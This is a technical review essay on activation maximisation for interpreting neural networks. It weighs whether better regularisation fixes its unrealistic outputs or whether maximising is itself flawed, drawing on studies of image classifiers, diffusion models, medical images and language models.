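# Activation maximisation: can better regularisation fix its failures, or is the method itself flawed?

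## What activation maximisation does and what counts as failure

Activation maximisation is a technique for explaining part of a neural network. It computes an input, usually an image, that makes that part respond as strongly as possible, and researchers study the image to work out what the part responds to. The literature also calls the technique "feature visualization", and the image it produces is a visualisation. Without added constraints, the search tends to produce something close to coloured static. Researchers disagree about whether the problem is how people run the search or the idea of searching for a maximum at all.

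### Units, and how to find out what excites them

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer calculates a new list of numbers (its activations) from the numbers it receives, and the last layer gives one score per category, such as "bell pepper" or "ostrich". Training sets the constants in these calculations, called weights, and nobody decides what an intermediate number should represent. A unit is whichever of these quantities a researcher wants to explain. It can be a neuron (one number at one position), a channel (the same detector applied at every position), a class output, or a direction in a layer's activations (a fixed weighted sum of many neurons).

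Researchers also study directions in a layer's activations, because single neurons often match nothing a person would name. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows a neuron in the classifier GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and cars. A common explanation, which *ADAPT* (2026) gives for language models, is that a layer holds more features than it has neurons and stores them as overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to recover those directions. It converts a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them inactive for any given input, and learns to rebuild the original activations from that list. The one in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) turns 768 activations into 8,192 features. Its training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the average size of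 the features, and the penalty keeps most of them inactive. Each entry in the longer list is a sparse autoencoder feature, which researchers can treat as a unit, like a neuron.

The interest in what excites a unit comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel recorded from a cell in a cat's visual cortex while showing the cat many images, and found that edges at a certain orientation made the cell fire. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, present activation maximisation as the same experiment on an artificial network. They searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch" and got images of trees without birds. When they erased the bird from a real photograph, the caption still mentioned a bird. The network had learned a correlation between birds and branches that could easily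 go unnoticed in ordinary accuracy figures.

A more direct way to study a unit is to run a large collection of real images through the network and keep those that excite the unit most. These are called its dataset examples, and they are the standard alternative to visualisations. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, call this arguably the most common way to interpret a direction that stands for a concept. But a photograph of a bird on a branch doesn't show which of the two the unit responds to, the top nine images may show only one of several things that excite it, and the collection may lack the image that would reveal what the unit detects. A synthetic image should make it clearer which feature the unit responds to, since the search starts from nothing and adds only what raises the activation.

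### The objective and the search

Write $x$ for an input image and $s(x)$ for the activation of the unit when $x$ enters the network, with the weights held fixed. Activation maximisation looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x s(x),$$

the input $x^*$ at which $s$ is largest. No formula gives the answer for a deep network, so the search climbs towards it in small steps:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \, \nabla_x s(x_t).$$

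Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla_x s(x_t)$ has one number per pixel, which measures how fast the activation would rise if that pixel's value increased. Training a network also uses gradients, but to adjust the weights instead of the image. The search ends at a local maximum, where no small change to the image increases the activation, though there may be higher maxima elsewhere.

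The plain objective already has a problem for the simplest unit, one that computes a weighted sum of pixels. A higher-contrast copy of a good pattern always scores higher, so no maximum exists. Researchers therefore restrict the search or subtract a penalty:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; s(x) - \lambda R(x).$$

$R(x)$ is a penalty that is large for images the researcher wants to avoid, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the activation. $R$ is the same function for every unit, which makes it a regulariser. A regulariser is any penalty, transformation or restriction on the search that favours some inputs regardless of the unit.

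*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) describes a complete run on ResNet-18, a standard classifier, adapted to ten categories of photograph. The unit is a sparse autoencoder feature that activates mainly on golf balls. The search starts from random noise. At each step it pads, shifts, rescales and slightly rotates the image, crops it to 224 by 224 pixels, and passes it through the network and then the autoencoder to get the feature's activation. It subtracts penalties for large pixel values and for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, then computes the gradient and changes the pixels to increase the result. Circular shapes emerge first, and the final image has the texture of golf balls. Such runs take a thousand steps or more; Olah and colleagues used 2,560.

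Nguyen and colleagues ran the search without any such help on the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, another classifier. This search also started from a random image, and it produced a fine-grained pattern that no person would recognise but that the network classified as a bell pepper.

The golf-ball image is weaker confirmation than it may look. Flovik chose the feature because it was active on photographs of golf balls, so the visualisation matches what he already knew. It is harder to use the method on a unit that nobody has yet labelled.

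Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) named the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They rescaled the image to a fixed overall size after every step, so their search was always constrained. On 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits and 12-by-12 patches of natural images, most random starting points led to roughly the same pattern. On 20-by-20 patches the search no longer settled on a single result, and they thought it was perhaps unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a higher-layer unit as images grew. However, they thought the same techniques would probably give good visualisations even for large images in convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the method to a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million photographs to recognise 1,000 categories.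 Their $R$ was the sum of squared pixel values, and they started from a blank image instead of noise. They maximised the raw class score rather than the class probability, because a search can raise the probability merely by lowering the scores of the other classes. Olah and colleagues then brought together the techniques that had accumulated by 2017 and published visualisations of every channel in GoogLeNet.

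Activation maximisation is still in use. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applies it to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design that lets every patch of the image influence every other. *ADAPT* applies it to sparse autoencoder features in language models, searching over prompts instead of pixels.

### Two kinds of failure

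People may say a visualisation has failed because it is unrealistic or because it is unfaithful, and it can be one without the other. An unrealistic image resembles nothing in the world, while an unfaithful one misrepresents what drives the unit on the inputs of interest.

An image can be unrealistic and still faithful to the network. Nguyen and colleagues trained CaffeNet on photographs whose colour channels they had put in the wrong order, as a software bug might do, and the visualisations came out in the same false colours. No natural photograph looks like that, but the images correctly showed what the network had learned, and a regulariser that corrected the colours would have hidden the bug. Fine-grained noise can also correctly show a weakness in the network. *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* (2024) reports that Linse and colleagues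 used activation maximisation to show that some poorly generalising networks are susceptible to high-frequency patterns.

Even a realistic image can mislead about what a unit detects, and this happens easily with photographs. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied a feature whose most active image patches suggest an open mouth. When they traced which parts of the image caused the activation, they found that the feature depended on eyes and a nose together. Synthetic images can mislead in the same way. Olah and colleagues show a visualisation with eyes and downward curves, which suggests that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads, but it responds mostly to fur. When they generated several images and forced them to differ, some had no eyes, and the dataset examples included a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

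Whether an image counts as a failure depends on which inputs are "of interest". The static labelled "bell pepper" is a true and useful finding for someone who worries about attackers and so wants to know about every input the network can receive, but someone who wants to know how the network handles ordinary photographs may learn nothing from it. Erhan and colleagues did not ask for realism. They tried forcing pixel values into the valid range, got worse results, and remarked that a picture of what a unit detects need not be a possible input.

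### The two positions

On one view, the failures come from the search. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) attributes them to "too many solutions", because an image has so many pixels that a great many inputs excite a given unit, and most of them are unrecognisable. The proposed remedy is to constrain the search with what people know about natural images. Zhu and Cangelosi reason the same way, and past results give this view some support. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced new regularisers because earlier images were hard to recognise, and the new images were clearer. Olah and Schubert's abstract for *Feature Visualization* reports that the obstacles are often optimisation problems with standard solutions. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that improving the technique improves the understanding of networks.

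On the other view, a maximum is the wrong thing to look at, however natural the image looks. Most ordinary inputs activate a unit moderately or hardly at all, while the maximum is a single extreme point, and two functions can share that point and differ everywhere else. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it"*, objects on conceptual grounds that regularisation is a "pre-interpretation". It expresses the state of the network in terms of natural images before anyone has looked at the result, so the researcher has put there part of what the viewer recognises. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite two studies that provide experimental evidence for this side. Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) found that synthetic images explain little more than highly activating natural ones, and Geirhos and colleagues found in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) that convolutional networks process synthetic images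 differently from natural ones.

The two camps disagree less than this suggests. Nguyen and colleagues accept that a powerful model of natural images raises the risk of a misleading picture. Olah and colleagues write that feature visualisation will never be fully satisfactory by itself. Offert recommends showing many images instead of one, which still relies on the method. The camps differ mostly in the kind of failure they have in mind. The evidence that regularisation works is largely better-looking images, and the critics can accept all of it because their complaint is about faithfulness.

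### Which repairs count as regularisation

People who agree on every experimental result could still disagree about whether better regularisation fixes activation maximisation, because "better regularisation" can refer to very different repairs. These repairs can be ordered by how much of the original procedure each one keeps.

1. A better penalty. The network, the unit and the maximisation stay the same, and the researcher changes $R$, or blurs and shifts the image during the search.
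2. A learned prior. A generative model trained on real images takes over the work of $R$, or the search considers only images that the model can draw. With $G$ for the generator and $h$ for the code it turns into an image, the objective becomes $\arg\max_h s(G(h)) - \lambda R(h)$. The picture now has two networks behind it, and it may be unclear which of them supplied a given detail.
3. Sampling instead of maximising. The procedure draws many images that are both plausible and exciting to the unit, and does not look for the single most exciting one. Erhan and colleagues had already compared the two: maximising yields a feature and leaves people to think of examples, while sampling yields examples and leaves people to find the feature.
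4. A differently trained network. A robust network, for instance, has learned to keep its answers when an adversary slightly alters the input. This changes $s$ itself. If the new visualisations look better, they describe the new network, and they explain the old one only as far as the two work alike.
5. A different method, such as dataset examples or tracing which parts of a real image caused an activation.

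The first two repairs are regularisation on any reading, since both still return a maximum for the original network. The boundary after them is less firm than it looks. Nguyen and colleagues write the search for a class $y$ as one update rule,

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x_t) + \epsilon_2 \nabla_x \log p(x_t) + \text{noise of size } \epsilon_3,$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the network assigns to the class and $p(x)$ is the probability of the image among natural images. With $\epsilon_2 = \epsilon_3 = 0$ this is the unaided search. A positive $\epsilon_2$ adds a regulariser, and a positive $\epsilon_3$ turns the search into an approximate sampler. So a defender of the method can describe sampling as regularisation with some noise added, and a critic can describe it as giving up on the maximum. The formula supports both.

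Olah and colleagues use "regularisation" more broadly still, placing approaches on a spectrum from unregularised search to dataset examples. This is consistent, because restricting the search to a fixed set of photographs does favour some inputs regardless of the unit. But it makes the rival method of selecting dataset examples a special case of activation maximisation, so the claim that better regularisation can fix activation maximisation could hardly be false. To keep the claim testable, the term needs a limit. The natural place for it is after learned priors, because the next step, sampling, no longer returns a maximum. With that limit, a success of sampling is evidence against maximising, whereas a definition that included sampling would make the same result a success for regularisation.

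## Evidence that unrealistic results recur across architectures, datasets and optimisers

Researchers have run activation maximisation on image classifiers, brain scans, tissue slides, robot controllers, image generators and language models, and without constraints it tends to return noise or gibberish in all of them. A critic can take this as a sign that the fault lies in maximisation itself, whatever the network.

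### The argument from recurrence

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The search returns unrealistic inputs for networks with different architectures and training data, and under different optimisers (the procedures that look for the maximum, such as gradient ascent).
2. If a failure persists when a factor changes, that factor did not cause it.
3. The failing cases have only one thing in common: they look for a maximum.
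4. Therefore maximising causes the failure, and a better regulariser can only hide it.

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) write in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* that unconstrained optimisation of a network's input will "inevitably" leave the range of inputs the network normally handles. They attribute this to the unpredictable behaviour of complex, non-linear networks outside that range.

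Defenders of activation maximisation can accept that unregularised searches repeatedly produce unrealistic results, since they add regularisers to prevent them. Recurrence counts against their position only if the failures also recur with regularisers in place, or if every new network needs its own fix. The most important results in each experiment are therefore those obtained with regularisation.

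### Optimisers

The classic results on optimisers come from Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014). *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* tested two trained networks, AlexNet, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, and LeNet, which reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The main search method was simulated evolution. It keeps the best image so far for each category, randomly changes a copy of one, and saves that copy in any category where the network gives it higher confidence than the current best. This method uses no gradients, so a quirk of gradients cannot explain the images it finds.

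The images had two encodings. In the direct encoding, every pixel value mutates independently. In the indirect encoding, a small network converts each pixel's coordinates into a colour, which makes symmetry and repetition likely and random noise unlikely. The indirect encoding is a regulariser because it favours orderly images whatever the category.

In fewer than 50 generations, evolution with a direct encoding produced static that LeNet labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. The indirect encoding produced strokes and bars that were equally unrecognisable and received the same confidence. The direct encoding mostly failed against a network trained on photographs. Its median confidence after 20,000 generations was 21.59%, although 45 categories reached 99% or more. The indirect encoding reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, similar to the figure for real photographs.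 People who did not know the category would still not have recognised these images. Gradient ascent also found unrecognisable images with high confidence, and regularising it made them more recognisable.

Each image consisted of 196,608 numbers, and blind mutation explores a space that large slowly, so direct evolution's poor score on photographs doesn't mean that high-confidence static is rare.

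On the website PicBreeder, people evolve images in the same indirect encoding by picking the ones they like. They have bred pictures that they could name, and an ImageNet network's top label is often related to the name. So the encoding contains images that both people and networks recognise. The automatic search missed them because its objective did not favour them.

The images it found still had features of their target categories. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the search needs only the features that distinguish a category, not the whole object. Maximising the network's confidence, which also depends on the scores of rival categories, encouraged this more than maximising the raw class score would have. The result may therefore not apply to a neuron in a middle layer, which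 has no rival categories to suppress.

### Architectures

Nguyen and colleagues also tested their evolved images on other networks. Some images scored at least 99.99% confidence on two networks that differed in their random starting weights or in their architecture. Others scored highly only on the network used to evolve them. The search therefore exploits both properties shared by networks trained on the same data and properties specific to one network.

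If each architecture needed its own repair, a fixed recipe should fail on a new one. Zhu and Cangelosi came close to testing this in 2025, when they used one recipe on MobileNet, InceptionV3, ResNet50V2 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The recipe builds the image from waves of different frequencies instead of pixels and transforms it randomly at each of 1,000 steps. The "ladybug" images had red and black spots on all four networks, and the "pineapple" images had yellow-green clusters. These results are evidence against a strong version of the recurrence argument.

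The vision transformer's images were more diffuse and lacked clear outlines. Zhu and Cangelosi see a trend with network size, from 4.2 million parameters in MobileNet to 86 million in the transformer. But the largest network was also the only transformer, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of architecture. They also show no unregularised images from the four networks, so readers can't tell how much regularisation helped each one.

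Diffusion models differ more from classifiers. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates pictures by removing noise in steps from a compressed image, called a latent, which a decoder then converts into pixels. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) searched for latents that excite units in one of the model's layers. They found the familiar fine-grained noise, and also a failure that doesn't occur in pixel searches. Most latent values in training lie between −3 and 3, and when the search went beyond that range, the decoder produced oversaturated pictures.

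Four of the regularisers came from work on classifiers: random transformations, a filter against fine detail, blurring of the gradient, and a penalty on differences between neighbouring values. Two more penalties were added to keep the latent's values in the normal range and its mean and spread near those seen in training. The new type of network therefore needed regularisers of its own, but the old ones were still useful.

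Even with these measures, every search that started from random noise ended in noise in a comparison on twelve units. Searches succeeded only when they started from an image that the diffusion model had generated while the researchers artificially amplified the unit. The researchers made this comparison before tuning the penalties, so searches with well-tuned penalties might not have needed a prepared image. Using a prepared image also risks introducing shapes that come from the random seed rather than the unit. At one setting, a house-like shape appeared for one channel and for unrelated channels that shared its seed.

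Results also varied between units in the same layer. Sparse autoencoder features produced human figures, roses and diagonal strokes that matched their dataset examples, while most raw channels produced no recognisable object. Smoothing helped the raw channels but harmed the autoencoder features. In early layers, a simple version of the search produced clear patterns without the full set of regularisers. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged all of this by eye, and their main results come from a single layer, but these differences are hard to explain by a flaw that affects every maximum equally.

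### Scans, slides and robots

Medical images test whether the regularisers depend on ordinary photographs. In *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data*, Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter (2022) trained three versions of a small convolutional network on brain scans. One learned to detect blurred circles and another sharp squares, which the researchers had added to the scans as artificial lesions. The third learned to tell male from female brains. They found the output of a plain search uninformative, so they tried five random transformations and two smoothing methods.

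With these, the lesions became visible. By the third layer, the images for the square-lesion network were full of near-square rectangles with sharp edges, and those for the circle network had softer, round shapes. The images for the sex classifier remained ambiguous. Besides having a different task, that network processed whole three-dimensional scans from 1,854 people and reached 92% accuracy, whereas the other two had 81,135 training slices and exceeded 99%. The researchers also knew what the lesions looked like, but nobody knows what a correct picture of the sex classifier's cue would look like, so its ambiguous images could be failures of the search or accurate pictures of a diffuse cue.

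Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, measured the loss of readability in a vision transformer that sorts patches of stained tissue into nine types. They built the visualisations from waves, as Zhu and Cangelosi did, and asked four pathologists to label both these and real patches. Agreement between the pathologists, measured by Fleiss' κ (1 is full agreement and 0 is no more than chance would predict), fell from 0.75 on real patches to 0.31 on visualisations.

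Agreement varied by tissue. The pathologists could still recognise fat, lymphocytes, normal mucosa and tumour, but they confused connective tissue with smooth muscle, which looks similar under the microscope. Agreement was even lower when the categories were eleven cancer types, but it was also lower on the real images, so part of the difficulty comes from the categories. Gustav and colleagues remark that techniques for convolutional networks do not transfer directly to transformers, but their results for distinct tissues suggest that much of the approach does transfer.

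Unrealistic patterns also appeared in robot controllers trained by trial and error instead of on labelled images. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, visualised units in networks that steer two simulated robot arms from 64-by-64-pixel camera images. Of the regularisers they tried, blurring combined with random rescaling and shifting worked best, but fine patterns remained. They attribute these patterns to strided convolutions, which are filters that move across the image several pixels at a time. Their searches took only 20 steps, while typical runs on classifiers take a thousand or more, so this is a weak test of what regularisation can do.

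### Text

Language models read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a token cannot change by a small amount the way a pixel can. Researchers in 2018 tried to get round this by treating tokens as continuous quantities, and failed on the language model BERT. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, worked with whole tokens instead. For a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens they maximise

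$$L_\lambda(t) = s(t) - \lambda H(t), \qquad H(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \log p(t_{i+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_i),$$

where $s(t)$ is the unit's activation and $p$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token after the ones before it. $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is high for text that the model finds improbable. With $\lambda = 0$ the prompts come out as gibberish.

No single $\lambda$ suits every unit, so Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO) maintains eight prompts at once, each with its own $\lambda$. At every step it uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, tries swapping them in one at a time, and keeps the best prompt for each $\lambda$. This produces prompts ranging from fluent to extreme.

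Thompson and colleagues applied EPO to Pythia-12B with 12-token prompts. They report fluency as perplexity, which is $e^H$. Ordinary text of that length has an average $H$ of 3.7, a perplexity of about 40. In one run they searched for prompts that make "dog" the next word, and measured how far its score exceeded that of the best alternative. For a prompt about animals that "can quickly startle a", which had a perplexity of 72, "dog" scored 1.58 below the best alternative. Most of the gain came before the text became incoherent. "Dog" led by 3.24 at a perplexity of 208, and by 4.62 at 18,840, where the prompt was mostly fragments of words and code.

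Neurons varied more. For each of six neurons, the readable prompt (perplexity below 100) that activated it most reached between 6% and 84% of the highest activation the search found.

EPO gave useful results for one neuron that responds to phrases like "for example". At a cross-entropy of 4, close to ordinary text, its prompts activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more than the best examples from 500 million tokens of real text. The search also showed that the misspelling "exmaple" activates it. Another neuron, in an early layer, responded strongly to list numbers, to words such as "nodal" and to "depending". Its maximum remained a mixture of these even with fluent prompts, and Thompson and colleagues could not work out what the neuron does.

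*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 205 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma and Llama models. It counted only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, which excluded most results of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a similar search with no fluency penalty. EPO prompts in that range activated the feature more than the strongest dataset examples for 95.1% of features, and more than prompts written by GPT-4o for 97.3%.

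These figures depend on a generous definition of fluency. A cross-entropy of 9 corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100, whereas Thompson and colleagues counted prompts as ordinary only below a cross-entropy of 6, though with a different model and prompt length. Graham and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between their measure and human ratings of a sample. This shows that the measure ranks prompts much as people do, but a prompt near the upper limit may still read badly.

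One variant of EPO strengthens the prior by having a second language model periodically rewrite the tokens that contribute least to the activation. It beat plain EPO on 60% of features and lost on 37%. The stronger prior helped the search find higher activations because single-token swaps get stuck where several words would have to change together. In such cases the search caused the failure, and a better prior helped to fix it.

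### Repetition survives regularisation

Regularising the search removes most fine-grained noise, but repetition remains. Many of the evolved images from 2014 repeated a single motif. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes the best gradient methods of its day as producing repeated fragments of objects that don't form a coherent whole. The square-lesion images of 2022 were full of rectangles, and in 2025 MobileNet's ladybug image contained a cluster of ladybugs.

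To test why evolved images often repeat the same elements, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand and ran the edited images through the network again. In many images the confidence dropped, though only slightly. The extra copies had therefore raised the score in those images, and a search for the highest score will keep adding copies as long as each one raises it.

Repeated copies of an object are better evidence for the critics than the noise is, because they appear under different optimisers and in regularised images, and have a demonstrated link to maximising activation. The regulariser in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* reduces the repetition by favouring the centre of the image, which matches the training photographs, where one object usually sits in the middle. But the network does respond more to several copies than to one, and the regularised image no longer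 shows this.

### The results compared

| Factor varied | What stayed fixed | Without regularisation | With regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoding in an evolutionary search (Nguyen and colleagues) | AlexNet, ImageNet categories | Static; median confidence 21.59% | Orderly but unrecognisable; median 88.11% |
| Architecture (Zhu and Cangelosi) | Search recipe | Not shown | Recognisable class images on three convolutional networks, more diffuse on a transformer |
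| Kind of unit (Szokalski and Modrzejewski) | Diffusion model, layer | Noise on all twelve units when the search starts from noise | Many autoencoder features readable, most raw channels not |
| Task and training data (Eitel and colleagues) | Basic network design, brain scans | Noise | Lesion shapes readable, sex classifier ambiguous |
| Real or synthetic image (Gustav and colleagues) | Tissue types, pathologists | Not shown | Agreement falls from κ = 0.75 to 0.31 |
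| Type of regulariser (Dai and colleagues) | Robot controllers, camera images | Not shown | Fine patterns reduced, not removed |
| Strength of fluency penalty (Thompson and colleagues) | Pythia-12B | Gibberish | Fluent prompts at 6% to 84% of the highest activation |
| Search method (Graham and colleagues) | 205 autoencoder features | Mostly outside the fluent range | Stronger than dataset examples on 95.1% of features |

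### Which cause the cases share

The table supports the first premise for unregularised searches. With regularisation, the results are mixed and vary at least as much between units as between architectures.

The second premise is too strong because different causes can produce similar-looking noise. A failure can recur across architectures even if each architecture contributes its own cause. Dai and colleagues trace the patterns left in their results to strided convolutions. Zhu and Cangelosi computed small changes that make a network misclassify a photograph. The changes for the transformer had a grid pattern that was fainter or absent for ResNet50V2, possibly because the transformer cuts the image into patches.

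The third premise is false as it stands, because the failing cases share more than the use of maximisation. Nearly all the networks were trained in the ordinary way, without adversarially altered inputs. All of them accept a very large number of possible inputs. In each unregularised case, nothing in the objective favoured realistic inputs. Any of these features could explain why unrealistic results recur, and each would need a different remedy.

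If ordinary training causes the unrealistic results, training networks differently should fix them. This can be tested by changing the training while keeping the architecture, data and search the same. Robust networks, the main exception to the pattern, support this explanation because their visualisations look more natural. But not every change in training helps. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained LeNet with the fooling images as an extra category, evolution still produced new fooling images, even after many rounds of retraining.

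*Human-aligned Deep Learning* offers a second explanation, that the input space is too large, in which case the remedy would be to search fewer dimensions. The evidence that size is the only cause is weak. Evolutionary search fooled LeNet, whose digit images have only 784 pixels, far faster than it fooled AlexNet, whose inputs are much larger. But the two networks also differ in many other ways, so a proper test would train one architecture on the same photographs at several resolutions and run the same search on each.

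Weak priors are a better-supported explanation. PicBreeder shows that recognisable images existed within the space of a search that failed to find them, and both text studies obtained fluent prompts by adding a fluency penalty. In a 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues compared seven image methods with different priors. The hand-designed priors matched only the local statistics of photographs, such as the colours of small patches. They judged that a learned prior gave the most natural overall structure, but called this judgement subjective. MACO, a 2023 method, bases its constraint on the frequencies in natural images.

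However, a strong enough prior will produce a realistic picture for any unit, so realism alone can't confirm this diagnosis. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that the images differ significantly depending on the regularisation. An experiment would need a control, such as running the same search on randomly chosen directions and asking people to match each picture to its unit. If people couldn't match them, the content of the pictures would be coming from the prior.

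The remaining possible cause is maximisation itself, which could be tested by keeping the same network and search method but aiming for an ordinary activation instead of the highest. The diffusion results suggest that extreme activation alone does not make an image unreadable. An autoencoder feature that normally reaches 3 to 4 went up to 10.6 and still gave clear diagonal strokes, although a raw channel that normally peaks at 3 to 5 reached 14.3 and gave a jumble of animal parts.

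Gustav and colleagues come closest to the direct test, although they designed their study for another purpose. Besides maximising class outputs, they generated images to reproduce activations averaged over groups of similar real patches, using the same network, image encoding and number of steps. The pathologists' agreement was 0.58 on these images, against 0.31 on the maximised ones. This favours the critics, but the averaged activations also came from a middle layer rather than the output, and they constrain the image far more tightly because they specify many numbers, while a class score specifies only one. To isolate the effect of maximising, one would have to generate images for the same class output at several levels, from typical to extreme, and have the pathologists label them all.

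## Why maximising drives the input away from natural images

Researchers have proposed five main explanations for why a search for the highest activation leaves the natural image distribution (the probability distribution of the ordinary images a network is meant to process). Some concern how the search moves, and others the network itself. The distinction matters for regularisation because a regulariser can change the search but not what the network responds to.

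### Many small changes add up

Take again the simplest unit, a weighted sum of pixel values, $s(x) = w \cdot x$, and suppose the search may change each value by at most $\epsilon$. Its best move is to raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one, which increases the activation by

$$s(x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)) - s(x) = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255. If every weight has size 0.001, changing each value by one step in the direction of its weight's sign raises the activation by 150,528 × 0.001 / 255, or about 0.59, yet the change is invisible. If the changes have random signs instead, most of their effects cancel, and the activation typically changes by √150,528 × 0.001 / 255, or about 0.0015,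 which is about 388 times less.

That ratio is the square root of the number of values, so it grows with the size of the image. For a digit image with 784 pixels, it is only 28. Camera noise almost never lines up with all the weights at once, but the gradient of $s$ is $w$, so the search moves along $w$ from the first step.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) to explain adversarial examples, which are ordinary inputs changed slightly and deliberately to make a network misclassify them. Szegedy and colleagues had found in 2013 that activation maximisation, the method used to make visualisations, also produces adversarial examples when it starts from a photograph of one category and targets another.

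One of the 2014 tests used a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% after Goodfellow and colleagues shifted every pixel by 0.25 in the most damaging direction. People can still read digits altered this much, and the pattern of shifts had no recognisable connection with either digit. Training on digits with random noise of the same size gave little protection. A neural network trained this way still misclassified 86.2% of the deliberately altered digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

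The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a formula for reversing a linear classifier's decision. Changing every value by $2|w \cdot x| / \sum_i |w_i|$, with the right signs, turns the score into its negative. With the weights above, an image that scores 0.5 needs a change of 0.0066 per value, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

Deep networks are not linear, though many are made of linear pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a straight line from an image to its adversarial version crosses more of these pieces than a line in a random direction, and concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation of adversarial examples. The finding rules out the exact linear formula, but small effects can still add up across several pieces if they keep pushing in roughly the same direction.

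High dimension explains why the search gains so much from small changes, but not why the result looks like static. In the linear case, the best pattern copies the signs of the weights, so it looks like static only if neighbouring weights have unrelated signs. This suggests constraining the search to smoother patterns. Suppose it must change each colour channel in uniform blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. If the signs within a block are random, the weights there largely cancel, and the gain falls from 0.59 to about 0.03. A unit whose weights had the same sign throughout each block would keep the full gain. A smoothness constraint should therefore give readable pictures of units that have some large-scale structure, but those pictures would leave out the scattered weights that are still in the network.

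### Non-robust features

Leaving out fine patterns does little harm if they play no part in how the network handles real photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that they often do play a part. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two categories labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ from a set $\Delta$ of permitted small changes:

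$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y f(x + \delta)\right] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful but doesn't meet this stricter condition. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.

To find out whether real data contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only non-robust features could help. They altered each photograph slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target category, then relabelled it with that category. The results look mislabelled to a person. For example, a picture of a dog might have the label "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

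| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, target chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target fixed by the original category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so guessing would score 10%. Restricted ImageNet groups ImageNet photographs into a few broad categories. In the training set for the bottom row, every dog might be labelled "cat", so a network that relied on what people see would call the dogs in the test "cats" and get almost everything wrong. The new network still classified many photographs correctly, so it must have learned from the slight alterations.

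In a companion experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features. To rebuild each image, they started from an unrelated photograph and altered it until a robust network's last hidden layer gave nearly the same activations as it did for the original. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a network that was accurate and resisted small adversarial changes. When they rebuilt the images using an ordinary network instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no resistance to such changes.

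On this account, some of the noise in a visualisation consists of features the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues cite *Feature Visualization*, which uses activation maximisation, among the methods that impose priors on explanations, and argue that such priors hide features that help the network predict.

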